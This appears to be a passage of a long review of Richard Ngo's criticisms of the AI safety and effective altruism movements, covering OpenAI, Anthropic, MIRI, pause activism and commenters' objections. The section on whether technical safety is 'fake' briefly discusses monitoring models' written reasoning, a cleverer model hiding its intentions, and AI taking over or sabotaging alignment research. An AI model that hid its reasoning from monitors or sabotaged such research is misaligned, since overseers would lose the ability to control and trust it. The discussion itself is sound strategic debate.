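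Other defenders say that Ngo has attacked a weak version of the argument. They point out that hardware was the main worry from the start, and that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treated an overhang in algorithms as less likely. Ngo asked one critic for a link to the best version so that he could answer it. The critic knew of no great account, which he put down to the difficulty of strategy and a shortage of public analysis, and recommended the posts by Christiano that Ngo had already quoted. Those are reasonable excuses for being unsure, but they don't do much to justify speeding up a technology that might kill everyone.

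### A chain of justification

Ngo describes a similar weakness in how people justified research at OpenAI, where the value of each step depended on the next. Amodei's larger models were supposed to help with RLHF, which would help with scalable oversight, which would help solve alignment.

This is fine in principle, since people who build microscopes contribute to medicine in much the same way. But the justification fails if any of the later steps doesn't happen, and Ngo thinks scalable oversight mostly didn't. Longer chains are also less likely to succeed. If each of the three steps had an even chance of working, the whole chain would succeed one time in eight. The larger model would be more capable right away, even if the later steps failed.

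Ngo says people lost track of how directly each kind of work addressed the problem. They came to see Christiano's work on RLHF as a central example of alignment research, although its purpose was to make other research possible. They then came to see Amodei as a central example of someone who cares about alignment, which helped him build Anthropic. Ngo's complaint is that the phrase "alignment research" covered so much that the community could no longer tell a circular argument from a sound one. He doesn't accuse any individual of arguing in a circle.

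A commenter challenged this account, noting that Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had very much liked one of its early RLHF papers. Another commenter said the praise was narrower than that, and that Yudkowsky was pleased the team had realised its method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how much. Ngo still called this surprising and useful evidence. It moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight. This is a significant concession, because a reasonable bet that went wrong is much weaker evidence of self-deception than a predictable failure.

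### Other explanations

One critic on LessWrong argues that pessimization is just ordinary failure. Activists take on hard problems against powerful opponents and sometimes lose. Their mistakes do more damage than usual because somebody is waiting to exploit them. Opportunists also use any popular cause for their own ends. With AI, some people heard that the technology would be huge and missed the warnings about danger, while some businessmen talked about safety to raise money.

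The critic accuses Ngo of comparing real activists with imaginary ones who never make mistakes, and thinks it would be fairer to compare them with whoever would have taken their place. Without the AI safety movement, the critic thinks, the people interested in advanced AI would have been optimists who barely noticed the risks. The critic also worries that anyone who tries something difficult and fails will now be accused of pessimization.

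Ngo agrees that the concept of pessimization is dangerous and could demoralise people. He says he has made the same complaint about "Moloch", the writer Scott Alexander's name for coordination failures, because it compares the real world to one with perfect cooperation. He would rather people encouraged each other to be virtuous than told each other to stop pessimizing, and he thinks virtues protect against several kinds of self-defeat at once. He is trying to describe the mechanisms more precisely, and says that if he fails, this should count against the idea. Until he succeeds, "pessimization" is mainly a label for a group of failures that may not have much in common.

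Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, thinks Ngo gives too little weight to how bad people are at strategy and philosophy in general. His example is MIRI, which Ngo treats more kindly than he does the AI companies. For years MIRI planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team that might have included just one philosopher. Wei Dai says that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding this plan.

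Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Wei Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and had not clearly retracted it until much later. He also cited Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had told him she remembered it recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI had largely moved on to a more limited kind of AI that would carry out a single decisive task.

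Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully". Its first step was to work out a theory of what agents are, so when MIRI got stuck, it had not spent vast amounts of computing power on systems it didn't understand. The two strategies did differ in how much damage they could do, but that doesn't answer Wei Dai's wider point. If people who faced few of the temptations found at OpenAI also planned badly, more courage and honesty would solve only part of the problem.

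Another commenter offers the simpler explanation that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak. Drawing attention to AGI was also bound to make some people race towards it. If no available strategy would have produced a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake. This could explain why alignment fell behind, but not why people who wanted it to get ahead chose to work on capabilities.

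Honest disagreement might explain that choice. Some people expect more capable AI systems to eventually do most of the work of alignment, so they could reasonably accept a lot of extra capabilities progress now. Another commenter points to simple enthusiasm. LessWrong grew partly out of a movement that hoped superintelligence would cure death, and many of its members still find each new model exciting. This commenter says that AI ethics researchers are at least as prone to seeking power, but they don't like AI and don't accidentally advance it.

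### Rationalisation and the choice of baseline

Ngo relies on his claim that people were rationalising because he doesn't think he can show that they did more harm than good. A commenter named Lukas questioned whether he can support that claim without weighing the harm against the good. The people Ngo criticises never said that speeding up AI was always wrong. They thought other benefits could outweigh the harm, so Ngo would have to compare the two to show that they failed by their own standards.

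Ngo answered that people rationalise by appealing to this kind of calculation, so he looks for signs of rationalisation in their arguments instead. One sign is that they hint at what would otherwise have happened without specifying it. Another is that they don't revise their views after an event as large as the launch of ChatGPT. He says the original version of Christiano's defence of RLHF didn't mention ChatGPT.

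Lukas accepted that very bad or inconsistent arguments can reveal rationalisation without a full accounting, but he wasn't convinced that Christiano's were bad enough. Even if they were, this would show only that people had reasons to distrust the reasoning, because a person can rationalise and still reach the right answer.

Another commenter, Tom, proposed a narrower charge. He thought it very unclear whether safety researchers had made the world worse overall, but quite plausible that they had pessimized their aim of differential progress, since they would have served it better by refusing to do capabilities work. Someone in the same thread objected to the word "pessimized", arguing that by that standard effective altruists have pessimized animal welfare, because animals would be better off if none of them had worked on the long-term future instead of on animal welfare.

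An invented example shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose that AGI and the methods for aligning it would arrive in these years:

| What the movement does | AGI arrives | Alignment methods ready | Years without them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It never exists | 2045 | 2065 | 20 |
| It does both alignment and capabilities work | 2035 | 2045 | 10 |
| It refuses to do capabilities work | 2042 | 2046 | 4 |

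Doing both capabilities and alignment work brings AGI forward by ten years and alignment by twenty, compared with a world that never had the movement. This halves the dangerous gap between AGI and alignment, so the movement has achieved its aim. Compared with refusing capabilities work, doing both brings AGI forward by seven years and alignment by only one. By this comparison, the movement looks like a failure because the gap is six years longer than it needed to be.

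The result also depends on the guesses in the last row. If researchers need powerful models to make progress on alignment, refusing to build them might delay the methods until 2055. The gap would then be thirteen years, and doing both kinds of work would be the better strategy. Ngo has clarified that pessimization is a direction, but this doesn't settle the question because he hasn't specified the starting point from which to measure it.

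Tom thinks it matters what people said they would do. He would judge them differently if they had said from the start that they planned to put a lot of effort into giving power to "the good guys". He calls their gradual shift toward this an amber flag, particularly since the good guys turned out to be themselves. The other commenter answers that seeking power was never much of a secret. MIRI had talked openly about a small group using AI to take one decisive action, and Anthropic's founders had probably always presented themselves as ethical people who deserved influence. But he agrees that Anthropic has probably moved from wanting safety people to be involved to wanting them to win the race.

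## Ngo's criticism of the movements' culture and strategy

Two years before he published his history of the AI companies, Ngo argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whether or not its members are selfish or power-hungry.

### Power and resistance

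Most of Ngo's examples are ordinary activities. People in AI safety raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to shape the values AI systems will have. They prefer to give jobs and grants to people who already worry about AI risk. They recruit students, some still in high school, and often oppose publishing research or releasing models.

Ngo didn't say that seeking power was wrong, since nobody can get much done without some power. But he thought the AI safety movement sought it more than most advocacy groups do, because its members judge actions by their consequences, believe the rest of the world will act too late, and concentrate on winning over elites.

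Outsiders can't see anyone's motives, so they look at who would end up with more power. Ngo thinks this is a useful habit because people often invent noble reasons for taking power after they have decided to take it. He saw the results in public hostility to billionaire philanthropy, in conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and in the rise of an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI. He expected the fights to get harder once people realised how much power AI brings, because those who are extremely good at winning power struggles would then join in.

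He advised the movement to do more work that the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people and preventing any one group from controlling AI. He also wanted it to care less about whether officials already worried about AI and more about whether they were competent. He later added the point he thought might matter most in practice, that people who believe it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well will try to control everyone who might spoil the plan. This provokes resistance, which makes them more worried, so they seek more control. He would rather they made contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

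One reader, Will Aldred, thought that safety advocates should also get better at winning power struggles. Others objected that Ngo was giving this advice while working at OpenAI, which the LessWrong version of the post didn't mention at first. One commenter said that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from acquiring more power than any company in history. Another thought that OpenAI would probably benefit if the AI safety community had less influence, and that Ngo still worked there partly because he sincerely believed things that suited the company.

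Ngo's post includes a disclaimer, and also says that AGI companies are strongly power-seeking but that people already take this for granted. His job at the time was a good reason to read him carefully, though he has repeated the argument more harshly since leaving. His comparison with other movements is weaker. When a commenter asked whether the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society had really sought less power, Ngo pointed to features he thought set AI safety apart but offered no measurements.

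The commenters had also found a gap in the argument, since people who want to stop a company that is gathering enormous power will need some power too. Ngo answered in another exchange that accumulating power provokes resistance by default, and that people who think they are clever enough to avoid this are mostly deluding themselves. This doesn't settle when power is worth the resistance. He later gave a more definite standard in *What just happened?*. He does not mind people who care about alignment gaining significant power, but he objects when they do it under false pretences or without the integrity to match.

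### The case for political thinking

Ngo developed the strategic side of this criticism in a talk that he gave at EA Global Boston, an effective altruism conference, and published in 2025. He divided the history of EA and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas. In the second, they mobilised, with large donors, popular books and new organisations, including OpenAI. In the third, their actions began to affect the whole world, through the launch of ChatGPT, international summits on AI safety and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor.

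Ngo thinks each wave requires different habits. A start-up can chase a few huge successes because the worst outcome is usually bankruptcy. Someone who shapes AI regulation can do as much harm as good, so aiming for a big impact is no longer enough. He also thinks that fixed moral rules, which might have prevented the fraud at FTX, give too little guidance in politics, where few actions clearly break a rule. He wants people to rely on good character there, and warns against putting anyone driven by guilt or a sense of heroic responsibility in charge of sensitive work.

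Ngo's cautionary example was environmentalism, which he said had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power and had since obstructed clean energy projects and geoengineering. The claim about causing climate change is far too strong, since people were burning coal and oil on a vast scale long before anyone campaigned against reactors. Ngo admitted that he was being provocative, told the audience to discount his claims by about a fifth, and credited environmentalists with directing money to solar power. Still, it is plausible that a popular movement can block some of the best solutions to its own problem. Ngo imagined the AI safety movement doing this by restricting open-source models that researchers need, or by centralising control of AI so much that an AI takeover becomes easier.

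To avoid this, he wanted the movement to study the large forces that move politics over decades. He praised Dominic Cummings, the strategist behind Brexit, for thinking about the cultural forces that shape nations while everyone else argued about economics. Ngo offered a model in which technology makes talented people far more influential while bureaucracy slows everything down. He said this was well outside his expertise and invited others to do better. The published transcript includes a correction withdrawing one of his examples, about the number of government employees. The model is too broad to use for choosing which AI policy to support, but it is an example of the thinking he finds missing from a movement that plans for the distant future and pays little attention to the next twenty years of politics.

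### Effective altruism and Anthropic

Ngo has since become more pessimistic about EA itself. In comments on the EA Forum, he called Anthropic "implicitly the cultural/financial/leadership center of EA" and said it was very plausible that the rest of the movement would mainly become a recruiting pipeline for the company. He thinks this would mostly be bad, and that the possibility is a reason not to judge EA student groups by how many members they place in jobs.

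This is a forecast, and Ngo says he wants to know how much of it has already come true. He first supported it with Oliver Habryka's claim that most EA talent was at Anthropic, then corrected himself because Habryka had been talking only about EA's AI safety talent. That group is much narrower, as it leaves out people who distribute malaria nets or campaign for farm animals and have no obvious route to an AI company.

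*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo comparing the community's trust in Anthropic with its earlier trust in OpenAI. He complains that Anthropic's supporters rarely discuss how much Dario Amodei's racing at OpenAI helped create the problem that Anthropic now says it is racing to solve. Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic, partly agrees with Ngo about where people should work. He thinks that speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world, and he recommends working for independent evaluators, government institutes or safety teams, including those inside AI companies. But he has found Anthropic's leaders reasonable and responsive to good arguments, and doesn't think they need more pressure from their employees.

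Ngo also doubts that EA's favourite tool, cost-effectiveness, is much use in AI safety. Funders can't easily tell who will do good research, or even which past research was good, and much of the difficulty is in avoiding harm. An advocate can calculate that AI safety is far more cost-effective than giving cash to poor people, but Ngo says a communist could make a similar calculation for a proletarian revolution. In both cases the result depends almost entirely on the worldview behind the numbers.

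### Pausing AI

In September 2023, Ngo was more worried about activists than about AI companies. He set out his fears in *richard_ngo's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he started on the EA Forum in 2020. He described two futures for AI safety and admitted that both were caricatures.

In the first, AI safety feels like early hacker culture. The brightest young researchers come because its members know more about the latest models than anyone else. They build things, develop good intuitions and do better alignment research, and when the public demands regulation, plenty of competent people are available to run it. In the second, AI safety resembles environmentalism. Activists tell machine learning researchers that they are "worse than Hitler", which Ngo says happened to a friend of his. Members feel guilty about paying for ChatGPT and think that anyone who isn't depressed can't be taking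 the danger seriously. They block useful alignment research because it might also advance capabilities, and the regulations they win have many gaps.

Ngo thought that campaigning for a pause risked bringing about the second future. He did not ask campaigners to stop, and said public pressure for strong regulation could be valuable. Ryan Carey called the choice a false dichotomy, because people could accept whatever activists got right and reject the rest. Tyler Johnston pointed out that someone could tell the opposite story, in which researchers make too little progress while drawing talent into capabilities work, and activists build a broad coalition that wins new laws and enormous funding. Holly Elmore, a pause campaigner, thought Ngo was treating the fact that he found activism depressing as evidence against it.

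Ngo answered that people do better research when they enjoy it, and that a movement's culture matters more than its stated strategy. These are fair reasons to care about morale, but they don't show that campaigning has to be gloomy. He also never explained why one movement couldn't include both hackers and campaigners.

In 2023, Ngo gave scalable oversight as an example of valuable research that activists might block, but he now predicts in *What just happened?* that work on it may remove the next big obstacle to more capable AI.

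By August 2026 Ngo was more excited about the pause movement than about the rest of the field, mainly because its members had the courage to oppose AI companies. He also thinks it can appeal to both left and right, which EA has struggled to do. Carl Shulman, an early writer on AI risk, argues that a pause would do more good later and that pausing now might use up the chance to do so later. Ngo objects to this as marginal reasoning, but he doesn't say why the timing wouldn't matter.

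His remaining doubt is that politicians could pass a law called a pause that lets only one party, or only the president's favourite company, have AI, or that hands all development to the military. A volunteer for PauseAI, one of the main campaign groups, replied that it has always asked for international limits on computing power, with verification, and avoids siding with any party or country. This is a good answer about what the campaign wants, but Ngo worries about what happens after politicians take over the demand. He thinks preventing misuse of it requires a better understanding of politics than almost anyone in these circles has.

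### Whether technical AI safety is a "fake" field

In May 2026 Ngo wrote on X that technical AI safety is a "fake" field. Max Nadeau replied that a method is limited, not fake, if it fails to generalise to systems much more capable than the ones researchers tested it on.

Researchers might be able to catch today's models misbehaving by reading the reasoning they write out. This method would eventually fail if a much cleverer model learned to hide its intentions, but it could still prevent serious harm before then. In a separate discussion of Ngo's views, another defender of the field argued that such monitoring, along with methods for restraining untrusted AI systems, could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, even if nobody could be sure of this in advance.

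Marks hopes to go further by using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. For this to work, each model must not take over or sabotage the research, and must be good enough at that research to keep its successor under control. Ngo thinks the plan is fragile because nobody can measure how close a model is to taking over, so the plan could seem to be working until it failed. He would prefer a test of whether AI systems are gaining more power for themselves than people gain by using them, though he admits it is hard to say what counts as control.

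Ngo's August post is more moderate than the word "fake" suggests. He says somebody should work on the possibility that alignment is fairly easy, and objects only when this work makes things worse if alignment is hard, for example by blurring the line between alignment and capabilities. That is quite close to Nadeau's position. "Fake" would be a fair description of researchers who knew their methods would fail and pretended otherwise, but a method's failure to generalise isn't evidence that they did. Even so, Ngo has given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry. He thinks people can no longer assume that work under that name is good for the world.

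### What Ngo wants instead

Ngo wants research that aims at deep scientific understanding, done by people of high integrity. He contrasts this with an engineering approach, in which people mainly ask whether something will work soon. His model is Darwin, who was fascinated by birds and beetles that other people found mundane. He praises recent studies of grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. He also admires Anthropic's early research on the inner workings of models. His own main interest is now agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, which he hopes will help align ordinary neural networks.

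Marks thinks Ngo has a warped view of how science progresses. He defends simple experiments like the early work on RLHF, and argues that practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real. Without applications, he says, researchers have to rely on their own sense of what is profound, which makes them vulnerable to intellectual fads. He notes that many people who study the inner workings of models consider their own field unhealthy and full of illusory progress.

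Marks also objected to telling scientists which questions they may ask. Ngo replied that he doesn't want such restrictions. He added that he admires only some of the early work on the inner workings of models, not the typical paper. He thinks agent foundations is making very important progress, and says he now understands why other scientists can take decades to recognise a breakthrough.

That may be true, but it makes his judgement almost impossible to check in the meantime. It is also an uncomfortable answer for anyone who expects AGI within a few years, whom Ngo advises to panic less about short timelines. Another commenter made a better argument for his position, saying that companies will eventually fix any safety problem that embarrasses them or costs them money. Solving those problems early may therefore gain little, while the obscure ones need as many years of thought as possible.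 Someone else replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it without being alarming enough for the world to wait for a solution.

Ngo's advice on conduct doesn't depend on this dispute. He tells people to act as though they were choosing for many others as well as themselves, because others will copy them and because people with similar beliefs tend to reason in similar ways. Anyone who does this is much less likely to join an unethical organisation to reduce the harm it does, or to justify racing by saying that they are the good guys.

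One commenter used the same rule to reach the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if everyone who feared extinction refused to build AI, only people without that fear would build it. People who follow the rule have to consider the combined effect of many similar choices, but they still have to predict that effect.

Ngo's post became part of a wider argument about working at AI companies. *Pragmatisation is the Way Forward*, published on 1 September 2026, links to it, as does a comment on another post from that month, *Dear God, Please Do Not Resign In Protest*. In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which gave blunter advice than Ngo's post.

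Ngo also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, then admit it when those beliefs turn out to be false or when their reasons change. He says if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded properly when the company began advancing them. By Ngo's account, no employee had publicly resigned over the change by August 2026. The proposal is probably his most useful, because it gives outsiders something to check without guessing at anyone's motives.

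A harsher proposal is to treat any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate as rationalisation, unless the person has already shown a lot of integrity. Lukas, who had questioned Ngo's charge of rationalisation, thought this would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good strategies. He preferred that people reason about consequences as honestly as they could, even though some would fool themselves. Ngo said that anyone without a better plan should go sit on a beach.

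Ngo thinks the community has often treated altruism as evidence of integrity. It trusts people who give to charity or become vegan, but altruistic people can be dishonest. He cites Bankman-Fried, who he thinks may have agreed with nearly all of EA's stated principles while lacking the ordinary ethics that EA takes for granted. Ngo puts more trust in people who criticise the powerful when few others will, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about it. To a lesser extent, he credits Anthropic's stand against the Trump administration.

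### The price of restraint

Jan Kulveit thinks Ngo underestimates how hard it is to live by these standards. At a retreat in early 2023, Kulveit's group in Prague discussed why language models were bad at long tasks and how to fix this, including by giving them space to write out their reasoning. The ideas looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group didn't publish them and worked on theory instead. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit believes that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous.

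He makes the same point about Kokotajlo. If Kokotajlo had been wiser, he might never have joined OpenAI, but then hardly anyone would have listened to him, and Ngo would not be using him as an example. Kulveit doubts that most people can keep giving up money and status without rationalising or suppressing much of what they want, and he would rather change the rewards.

Ngo replied that he is trying to influence a few people who are already close to managing it. If they do it well, he said, others will find it easier to follow, and he would accept a smaller community that excluded people who can't sustain the sacrifice. He thinks a community that gives credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run. But he conceded that the writer Ben Hoffman's experience supports Kulveit's case, because Hoffman had criticised the movement's relationship with OpenAI much earlier and most of the community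 barely noticed him.

Other commenters disagreed about how the community treats such people. One complained that former lab employees are invited to speak while Scott Garrabrant, a leading theorist of agent foundations, is ignored. Habryka answered that he is much more likely to invite Garrabrant to his events than anyone who used to work at a lab. Another commenter said that Ngo's contrarian posts have probably won him more respect than he had at OpenAI, so he may be following incentives too.

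Kulveit's group has had more money since 2026 and is growing, but he still thinks it is difficult to give people credit for what they didn't do, because someone who never had an idea can claim to have held it back. One commenter suggested that researchers publish a coded fingerprint of each dangerous idea, so that they could keep it secret now and prove later that they had written it down. Another commenter had considered doing this with his own ideas but decided against it, because showing that an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, and he did not intend to pursue it.
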